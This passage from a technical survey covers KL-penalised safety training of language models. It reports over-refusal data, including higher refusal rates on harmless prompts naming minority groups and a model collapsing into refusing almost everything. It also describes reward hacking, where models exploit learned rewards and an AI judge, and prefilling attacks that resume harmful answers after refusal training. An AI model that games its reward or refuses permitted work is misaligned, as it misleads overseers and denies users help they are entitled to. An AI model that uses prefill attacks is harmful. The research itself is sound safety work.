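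*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's early training data, reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It also counts the work of implementing a method as part of the tax, since developers avoid methods that are awkward to adopt. Safety training can damage other abilities, as the early studies found, but calling the damage "inevitable" now looks too strong, and no single figure for the tax applies across methods.

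### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Testing every ability takes a lot of time and compute. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence reliably predicts how much general capability a model loses. If they are right, a developer could tune β by monitoring KL divergence alone.

Their main controlled experiment used a small three-layer network trained to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity, so it could solve the task perfectly with either a small or a large change in its outputs. A curve based on forward KL, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. Reverse KL reached an R² of 0.93, and no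 measure of change in the weights exceeded 0.58.

To test the explanation directly, they also calculated which perfectly correct way of labelling the digits was closest to the original network's outputs, then used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. The fit was weaker (R² = 0.71) for Qwen2.5-3B, a language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use.

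Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27, so a straight line accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

The study's design probably explains part of the gap. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks on which KL has very different scales. Supervised training of Llama-3.2-1B on instructions gave a KL of 61 and a 26-point drop on other tasks, while training on the puzzles gave a KL of 1,255 and a 24-point drop. They also estimated KL from only 100 examples. Both choices would lower the correlation even if KL predicted forgetting well within each task.

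However, the relation sometimes fails within a task too. When the same model was trained on general knowledge, using its own correct answers gave a KL of 39 and a 35-point drop, while using a larger model's answers gave a higher KL of 48 but a smaller drop of 29 points. In both studies, reinforcement learning moved models less than supervised training and caused much less forgetting.

Later results are mixed:

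- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, from only six data points per setting.
- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting tracked KL under evolution strategies, which improve a model by testing random changes to its parameters, but not under GRPO. The GRPO models barely drifted, so there was little variation in KL for forgetting to track.
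- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) proposes that damage to a model's internal circuits explains some of what KL misses.

A developer can therefore use KL as a warning when comparing runs of one model on one task. It cannot replace task tests, and a level that is safe in one project may be unsafe in another. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned models on mathematics, helpfulness fell consistently once drift reached about 0.3 nats per token. That is 30 nats over a 100-token reply, compared with 0.051 nats for removing the threat exactly in the running example, so 0.3 nats per token is far too loose a limit for suppression.

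### What this implies for β

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero. Forgetting was about the same with and without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions. Plain REINFORCE also forgot little, so they attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the penalty or GRPO's advantage calculation. Raising β may therefore not restore accuracy lost during a reinforcement learning run. But their rewards came from checking answers, so the earlier reasons for keeping the penalty with a learned judge still apply.

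The KL penalty matters more when the training data are fixed, as in the simplest form of unlikelihood training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL term to supervised training. With a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned the new task as well as it did without the penalty and forgot less, but it still forgot a good deal. A weight of 0.01, combined with general text mixed into the training data, almost eliminated forgetting and slowed learning only mildly. A sweep of α should therefore include runs with a KL term or ordinary text. Otherwise, researchers may blame the unlikelihood loss for damage that a simple addition would have prevented.

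### Why one penalty suits some examples badly

The same β applies to every prompt, although prompts with different starting harm rates need different values. A β of about 0.25 cuts harm from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, but reaching 0.1 percent on the half-written threat would require a β of about 0.11. Using 0.11 everywhere would amplify the reward model's errors on the easier prompts.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the shared weight with one for each training example. Their objective is to keep the model close in KL to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. The constraints are that refusal must be likely enough on every unsafe prompt and unlikely enough on every safe one. If v is the amount by which an example misses its threshold (negative if it meets it), λ is that example's weight and c is a constant, the constraint pushes on the model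 with strength

max(0, λ + 2cv).

After each step, λ rises if the example misses its threshold and falls towards zero if it meets it. With c and the step size for λ both set to 1, an example that keeps missing by 0.5 gets a push of 1.0, then 1.5, then 2.0. An example that meets its threshold from the start gets no push. A fixed penalty would keep pushing on both examples, and in the experiment it pushed too hard against refusing safe prompts and too weakly towards refusing unsafe ones.

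The researchers trained a Llama-7B model on about 12,000 unsafe prompts about violence, financial crime and privacy. They compared their method with Safe-DPO, a version of DPO for safety, and with constraints on the average over examples, which use one adjustable weight. A win rate of 50 percent means that GPT-5.1 rated the answers as equal in quality to the starting model's.

| Method | KL on ordinary instructions | Win rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless replies |
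|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Safe-DPO, strongest setting | 2.69 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraint, loosest | 0.34 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, tightest | 0.17 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Constraint on each example | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Constraint on each example, most relaxed | 0.09 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Constraining each example beat Safe-DPO on every measure. The tightest average constraint came close to the per-example constraint in this table, but its results varied far more across random seeds. The share of harmless replies averaged 96 ± 2 percent with the per-example constraint and 78 ± 30 percent with the average constraint. Safe-DPO's strongest setting averaged 47 ± 30 percent, so its 78.6 percent came from a lucky run. A sweep with one seed per setting could easily lead to choosing the wrong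 method.

The gain came from the hardest examples. In the worst 5 percent, violations averaged 0.09 with a constraint on each example, 0.31 with the average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a separate search-ranking task, Hounie and colleagues tightened the average constraint and increased the fixed penalty, but the biggest violations remained. Both changes mostly improved examples already close to their thresholds.

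This is good evidence against a uniform penalty, with some limits. The model is small and old, and the comparison does not report how often it refuses harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The constraints also require a refusal on every prompt labelled unsafe, so they would replace a calm email as well as a threat. With a different safety dataset, the constraints changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but hardly at all on held-out ones, so a developer cannot assume that a model that meets every constraint in training will also meet them on new users' prompts.

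### Uneven costs for minority groups

An average over prompts can also hide losses that affect particular groups of people. Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One detoxification method, which steers the model's internal activity with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Strengthening another method raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found a larger loss on African-American English.

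Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often marked it as toxic, and much of the text that is actually toxic names minorities, so classifiers learned to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. The four methods they tested did not include KL-penalised reinforcement learning or unlikelihood training, but a reward or a set of marked tokens from such a classifier would carry the same bias, and a stronger setting would enforce it more thoroughly.

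In chat models, the bias now shows up as refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6 percent overall. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Despite these refusals, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful prompts about Jewish people unsafely more often than average, though both rates were below 0.2 percent. The largest failure in the audit was on prompts about mental disability, where Airavata gave unsafe answers 9 percent of the time.

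*The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports the highest refusal rate, 42 percent, on survey questions about LGBTQ+ topics, although models were reasonably accurate when they answered. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more refusals for prompts naming transgender people than for those naming men. Such a gap is over-refusal only if the prompts are harmless, so a test needs harmless prompts that differ only in the group they name.

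Refusals are usually counted by searching for phrases like "I cannot", which can miss most of a model's failures to help. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 1,743 replies in which Google's Gemma 3 failed to do what the user had asked. Only 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and 630 of these went to users who had said they were Black. Explicit refusals were most common for users who had said they were White, so a phrase search would have misidentified the group most affected.

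## How the KL penalty fails: wrong rewards and lost variety

Sweeping β shows which values damage a model, but not why. Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of errors in the reward and to keep acceptable replies varied. It can fail at either even when training reaches the exact optimum, because the optimum may itself be a bad model.

### Over-optimisation

In the 2023 study mentioned earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a learned reward kept rising after the score from a stronger reward model had begun to fall. They called this over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, including DPO. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

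Rewards built from explicit criteria have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model rewarded for meeting a list of criteria on medical questions. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept climbing to 72 percent. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak.

A low KL divergence does not rule out over-optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO lost accuracy within the first tenth of the run.

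| Step | Logged KL | Training reward | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

These accuracies come from only 84 questions, but accuracy also fell in the full run, where 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL figures are probably averages per token, in which case a 300-token answer at step 45 had drifted by about 2 nats. Even so, a developer checking the KL log for large values would have seen nothing alarming.

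Depending on the errors in the reward, true quality can rise and then fall, improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every reply. Such a reward still ranks replies perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. Errors do damage when they favour the replies that training moves towards. A developer therefore can't work out a safe amount of KL from someone else's curve of quality against KL.

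### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that for some kinds of error in the reward, no limit on KL divergence above zero is tight enough to prevent this. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. The result depends on how often X is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), as with large movements in stock prices. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

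If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target M and any KL limit above zero, some model has an average reward above M and stays within the limit. The proof constructs such a model by making replies with rewards above a high threshold slightly more common. For example, training might raise the chance of a reward above t from 1/t³ to 10/t.

| Threshold t | New share of replies above t | Gain in average reward | KL from the reference model, in nats |
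|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

As t grows, the selected replies become rarer but their rewards grow in proportion, so the gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Increasing β does not prevent this. Even at β = 10, the penalty in the last row is 0.003, against a gain of 15. In that row, 99.999 percent of replies follow the same distribution as before, so a model that wrote threats 5 percent of the time would still do so. If true value is light-tailed, it can barely change when the KL divergence is this small.

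The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which could still improve true value. They are more worried about capping the KL divergence or adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once the model has reached the KL limit, it can still gain reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and it can make room under the limit for this by giving up quality elsewhere.

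### When the penalty works

If the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error X is also independent of true value V, and V has no upper limit, lowering β raises average true value without limit. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum helps explain why. It multiplies each reply's probability by e^((V + X)/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, e^(X/β) has the same average effect on good and bad replies, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

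Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

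This is reassuring about the extreme failure, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and tested only two reward models. It also doesn't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw over-optimisation with similar learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those rewards were not independent of quality. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for ordinary replies. Nearly all the highest scores then go to ordinary replies, however light the tails are.

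Other divergences can give a stronger guarantee. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare replies common more heavily than KL does. Any fixed limit on this divergence then keeps the gain in reward finite. The proof covers reward tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not the power law in the table above.

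### Why a bounded harm classifier can still mislead

A harm classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 avoids the extreme case, because no reply can earn a huge reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the average reward can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. This limit no longer holds if a developer uses the classifier's raw logit as the reward, since a logit has no upper limit. With a bounded reward, however, a mild insult and detailed instructions for a crime may both score close to 0, so training would penalise the second little more than the first.

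A bounded reward can still be wrong about particular replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three replies, where the reward is based 60 percent on true acceptability and 40 percent on an irrelevant feature, such as a reassuring tone.

| Reply | Original probability | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
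| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability on the original model's replies, so a developer who tested it on those replies would trust it. But it gives the worst reply the highest score. The next table applies the formula for the KL-penalised optimum at several values of β.

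| β | Probability of the bad reply | Average reward | Average true acceptability | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

This is a small example of over-optimisation. Training first replaces mediocre replies with good ones, which the reward correctly scores higher, and then replaces the good replies with the bad one. The penalty works as long as β is large compared with the reward gap of 0.02 between the good and bad replies. A developer who knew about that gap would correct the reward instead, so in practice developers have to guess β and can check the guess only with independent scores.

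Other remedies are meant to keep the model where the reward is accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links a reward model's accuracy to how flat the objective is around the trained model's parameters, and penalises large gradients to favour flat regions. The gradient penalty beat a KL penalty in several experiments, and on mathematics tasks it stopped the model from exploiting an AI judge. Wang and colleagues, whose own method hedges against errors in the reward model, also tested the standard robust approach of assuming the worst plausible reward. Extra caution alone was not enough, as the robust approach's held-out score peaked at 0.79, below ordinary PPO's 1.20.

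### How a small β removes variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss of variety by comparing pairs of replies. As before, a reward gap of Δ multiplies the ratio of two replies' probabilities by e^(Δ/β). With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^100, or about 10^43. If two replies start out equally likely, the model will in practice never produce the one with the lower reward.

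In the running example, suppose a judge scores refusals 1.1, slightly above the two safe answers at 1 each, and scores the threat 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent originally. At β = 0.01, the original ratio of refusals to safe answers is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy refuses 99.997 percent of the time.

The KL penalty is active throughout, but it is too weak to prevent the model from always refusing. Compared with removing the threat exactly, always refusing raises the average reward by 0.037. It also adds 0.46 nats of divergence, but at β = 0.01 this increases the penalty by only 0.0046. Always refusing therefore still scores higher, so better exploration would not help, as with reward alone.

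The value of β also determines when a rare reply with a high score becomes more likely than a common one. If the judge instead scores talking in person 0.1 higher than refusing, the two are equally likely when β equals 0.1 divided by log(0.60/0.10), or 0.056. Below that value, talking in person is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of prediction in a small simulation, where the formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132 and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

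Switching to forward KL reduces the concentration but doesn't remove it. With the same preference for refusals and β = 0.01, the forward KL optimum refuses about 97 percent of the time. This matters for GRPO because its usual penalty acts like forward KL.

### Full support and practical variety

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the KL penalty prevents the collapse that pure reward maximisation causes. Their argument and the calculations above use the same formula but concern different properties. For any β above zero and any finite rewards, the KL-penalised optimum has the same support as the reference model, meaning that both give a probability above zero to exactly the same replies. Pure reward maximisation does not guarantee this.

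A model with full support can still show users almost no variety. At β = 0.01, the calm email keeps a probability of about 0.00002, and a sample of 1,000 replies has a 97 percent chance of containing only refusals. Entropy is a better measure of practical variety than support. It is the sum of −p · log p over all replies, and raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely replies that would be just as varied. The reference model has an entropy of 1.03 nats, equivalent to 2.8 replies. Removing the threat entirely lowers this number to 2.4, while the biased reward at β = 0.01 lowers it to 1.0.

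The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also lists equal rewards among the settings that lead to a concentrated optimum. When answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps their proportions from the reference model, so a rare answer stays rare. This is a problem when the aim is to discover unusual solutions, but suppression usually aims to keep those proportions. Suppression risks losing variety when rewards are unequal and β is low.

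### Correcting the reward to preserve variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the good replies in a batch, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good reply y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ),

while the rewards of other replies stay the same. The extra term compensates for a low original probability, so all good replies are equally likely at the optimum. In the running example with β at 0.01 and a threshold of 1, the refusal is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.1. The calm email gets 1.109 and talking in person 1.118. Each then has a probability of one third.

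The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a learned reward and tested it with a different reward model.

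| Method | Training reward | Score from the other reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA beat RLOO on the independent score despite a slightly lower training reward, so spreading probability over more answers may also reduce over-optimisation. The evidence on variety is weaker. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version clearly produced more distinct answers than RLOO. Neither version restored the original diversity of meaning. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the existing method, with similar overall diversity.

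None of these tests involved harmful text, and MARA is risky with a reward that measures only harm. A string of random letters is harmless, so it would pass the threshold. If its log-probability is 1,000 nats below the anchor's, the correction at β = 0.01 adds 10 to its reward, ten times what a reply earns for being harmless. In the chat experiment, the reward model rated overall quality, which should keep gibberish below the threshold. For suppression, giving every reply above the threshold the same reward is simpler. The judge's slightly higher scores for refusals then have no effect, and the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among those replies, but training no longer improves them.

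### Collapse with yes-or-no rewards

If all acceptable replies earn the same reward, the ideal optimum is varied, but a real network may be unable to reach it. Dymetman shows that lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, can then favour a collapsed model, which produces only a few different replies. As β shrinks, a small advantage in the share of acceptable replies outweighs any difference in KL divergence.

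Suppose that, in the running example, training can produce only two models. One keeps the safe replies in their original proportions but still writes threats 0.5 percent of the time, and the other always refuses. The first scores 0.995 − 0.035β and the second 1 − 0.511β, so the model that always refuses scores higher once β falls below about 0.01. It is also easy to learn, since it can give almost the same reply to every prompt.

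In Dymetman's experiment with three-symbol sequences, the model could not represent the ideal distribution, and it collapsed onto fewer sequences at lower values of β. At β = 0.2, three of the nine valid sequences had 97 percent of the probability. At β = 0.1, a single sequence had 97 percent. Entropy eventually fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the ideal distribution. A more flexible model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed when training started at a very low β, because the early updates pushed it towards a single sequence. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β in stages.

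*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximising the average reward, because common replies then gain probability faster than equally good rare ones, as in the squeezing effect. It proposes dividing each reply's reward by the share of the sampled group that gives the same reply. If six of ten replies are refusals and one is a calm email, a reward of 1 becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for each refusal and 10 for the email. Free text rarely repeats exactly, so a developer would first have to sort replies into types. Like MARA, the method aims to make equally rewarded outcomes equally common instead of keeping their original proportions.

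Another option is to minimise forward KL from the ideal distribution to the model, which penalises the model for dropping acceptable replies. Dymetman notes that this requires samples from the ideal distribution, which can be hard to get. In suppression, a developer can get them easily by sampling from the reference model and discarding the threats. However, the best model by this measure in the toy experiment still produced mostly invalid sequences, so preserving variety can leave much more unwanted output.

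### What the training logs show

The reward curve alone cannot reveal any of these failures, because it can look healthy in all of them.

| Failure | Training reward | Score from an independent judge | KL divergence | Entropy of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Often rises, then falls | May stay small | May rise or fall |
| Heavy-tailed error | Average jumps, median barely moves | Flat | Near zero | Almost unchanged |
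| Collapse | High and steady | May stay high | Levels off | Falls towards zero |

To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs to score saved checkpoints with a judge that was not used in training. *Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between the training reward and true accuracy over recent replies. In the legal model, this correlation stayed near zero and was often negative, which showed that the reward was no longer measuring accuracy. Reply length and frequently repeated phrases are additional signals that are easy to track. To detect heavy-tailed errors, the developer should log the median and highest reward in each batch as well as the average, and read the highest-scoring replies.

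Collapse is easy to miss if a developer logs only rewards. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, most runs reached a reward of about 1 whether they produced both numbers or only one. The developer should therefore also sample many replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, including ordinary ones, and record their entropy and the share that are refusals. Some fall in entropy is normal, since removing the threat in the running example lowers it from 1.03 to 0.88 nats. If entropy instead approaches zero while the KL divergence settles near 0.51 nats, the model has learned to always refuse.

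## Testing whether suppression lasts

A developer who says that suppression worked may mean any of three things. The first is that the model rarely produces the harmful output on ordinary prompts, which the developer can test by sampling many replies to held-out prompts. Most of the harm rates so far come from this kind of test. The second is that the model still avoids the output when a reply has begun in an unusual way, which the developer can test by supplying the start of a harmful reply and scoring what the model writes next. The third is that the model still avoids the output after more training, which the developer can test by fine-tuning a copy on new data and repeating the other two tests.

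A model can pass the first test and fail the others. Suppose training lowers the probability that a reply starts with "Watch" from 10 percent to 0.2 percent and changes nothing else. "Watch your back" then falls from 5 percent of replies to 0.1 percent. But if a reply already begins with "Watch your", the model still continues with "back" 80 percent of the time.

Unusual openings can occur without an attacker, because random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely first word and some applications supply the first words of a reply to set its format. Hostile prompts often work by making such an opening more likely, so RePULSe's robustness test is also relevant to the second claim.

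### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real chat models resemble this example. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. For 330 harmful requests, they took harmful answers written by another model and measured the reverse KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. In the example above, the divergence would be 0.095 nats at the first token and zero at the next two.

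They also showed that a model needs to learn very little to look safe. The base Llama model answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1 percent when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed on ordinary prompts by teaching only the opening.

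KL divergence concentrated at the start of an answer suggests that suppression may be fragile, but doesn't prove it, because a base model that already tended to abandon harmful text would need little change at later tokens. Starting the model's answer with harmful text tests this directly. The Llama chat model almost never answered these requests harmfully by itself, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0 percent when given the first 40.

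### Why training concentrates on the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest confidently, so there is little left to learn. Ordinary training raises a token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, and 0.9 for an opening token with probability 0.10. They prove that if later tokens are nearly certain, both methods barely change them. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities of later tokens rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The factor is still 0.5 at that probability, so the real effect must be weaker than in the proof.

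The proof does not cover reinforcement learning. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses the KL-penalised objective by following the chance of harm as a reply unfolds. For the reply "Watch your back", that chance under the reference model is 0.05 before the first word, 0.50 after "Watch", 0.80 after "your" and 1 after "back". At each position, the harm term's gradient equals the covariance between the chance of harm after the next token and the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. No word after "back" changes the chance of harm, so the covariance there is zero and the harm term provides no training signal for those later words.

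Young's conclusion that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives holds only after the point where the reply's harmfulness is settled. After "Watch your", the reply can still end harmlessly, and the KL-penalised optimum is very different from the shallow model. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would continue with "back" about 0.02 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the shallow model. A further theorem, that drift at each position tracks how much that position determines whether the reply is harmful, assumes that the reward is weak relative to the KL penalty, but suppression normally needs a strong reward.

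Missing samples explain the rest. As Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has almost stopped opening with "Watch" almost never generates the later words during reinforcement learning, so training cannot correct them. Shallow alignment therefore affects reinforcement learning too, but for partly different reasons. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more loosely that, in all three methods, early tokens receive larger gradients because every later prediction depends on them.

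Token-by-token unlikelihood training on a fixed set of threats avoids the sampling problem because it penalises "back" after "Watch your" no matter how rarely the model now generates "Watch your". It also penalises "back" more heavily than "Watch". This should make the suppression deeper, but none of these papers tested whether it does.

### Teaching a model to recover

If training never reaches the later token positions, a developer can add training examples that do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half the cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. The harm rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent with five tokens of harmful text supplied, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent with 40 tokens. The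 model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

Lyu and colleagues found that this remedy worked less well when the harmful text came partway through a refusal instead of at the start. In their own version, they tried 32 positions in each refusal, picked the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table gives harm rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

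| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Each kind of recovery training did best on the test that matched it. When the harmful text came first, training Gemma-2-9B on the worst position was clearly worse than training it from the start (29.2 against 22.6 percent at 100 tokens). A developer should therefore reserve at least one kind of disruption for testing.

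For reinforcement learning, Young proposes adding a penalty whenever a model given a harmful opening fails to produce a word that signals a change of course, such as "Sorry". Once the harm is settled, a penalty of weight μ multiplies the odds of such a word by e^μ. With μ at 5, a 0.1 percent chance of such a word at a given token becomes 13 percent. Discounting the penalty at later tokens can limit the KL divergence. However, the objective rewards particular words, so a model could apologise and then carry on with the threat.

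### Moving the decision before the answer

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accepted that a few early tokens will decide the reply, so they trained the model to write an assessment of what the user wants, and then a decision to comply or refuse, before each reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL weight of 0.001, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. In the version that needs no judge, the reward was 1 if the last decision matched the known type of conversation and an actual reply followed.

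| Model | Safe replies to multi-turn attacks | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Harmless prompts refused (XSB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

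The safety gains are large. In Llama they come mostly from training, but in Qwen the format alone accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. The trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in one set, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of the loss of helpfulness as modest.

The KL divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the new format is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply. Training has therefore moved the change to a longer stretch of text without extending it through the reply. When Ma and colleagues fixed the decision as a refusal and then supplied harmful text, the trained Llama model did well with short passages but gradually worse with longer ones. The trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one. The researchers exclude this from the attacks they defend against,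 because users normally control only their own side of a conversation.

*SAVeR²*, which also trains a model to reason about safety, reports a deeper change, with per-token KL divergence staying high throughout replies on safety data and low on general data. This is compatible with Young's proof, because when a model reasons first, it may take much longer to settle whether the reply will be harmful. But high divergence shows only that the model's predictions have changed, so a developer still has to test whether the model recovers when a reply starts badly.

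### How training methods shape refusal inside the network

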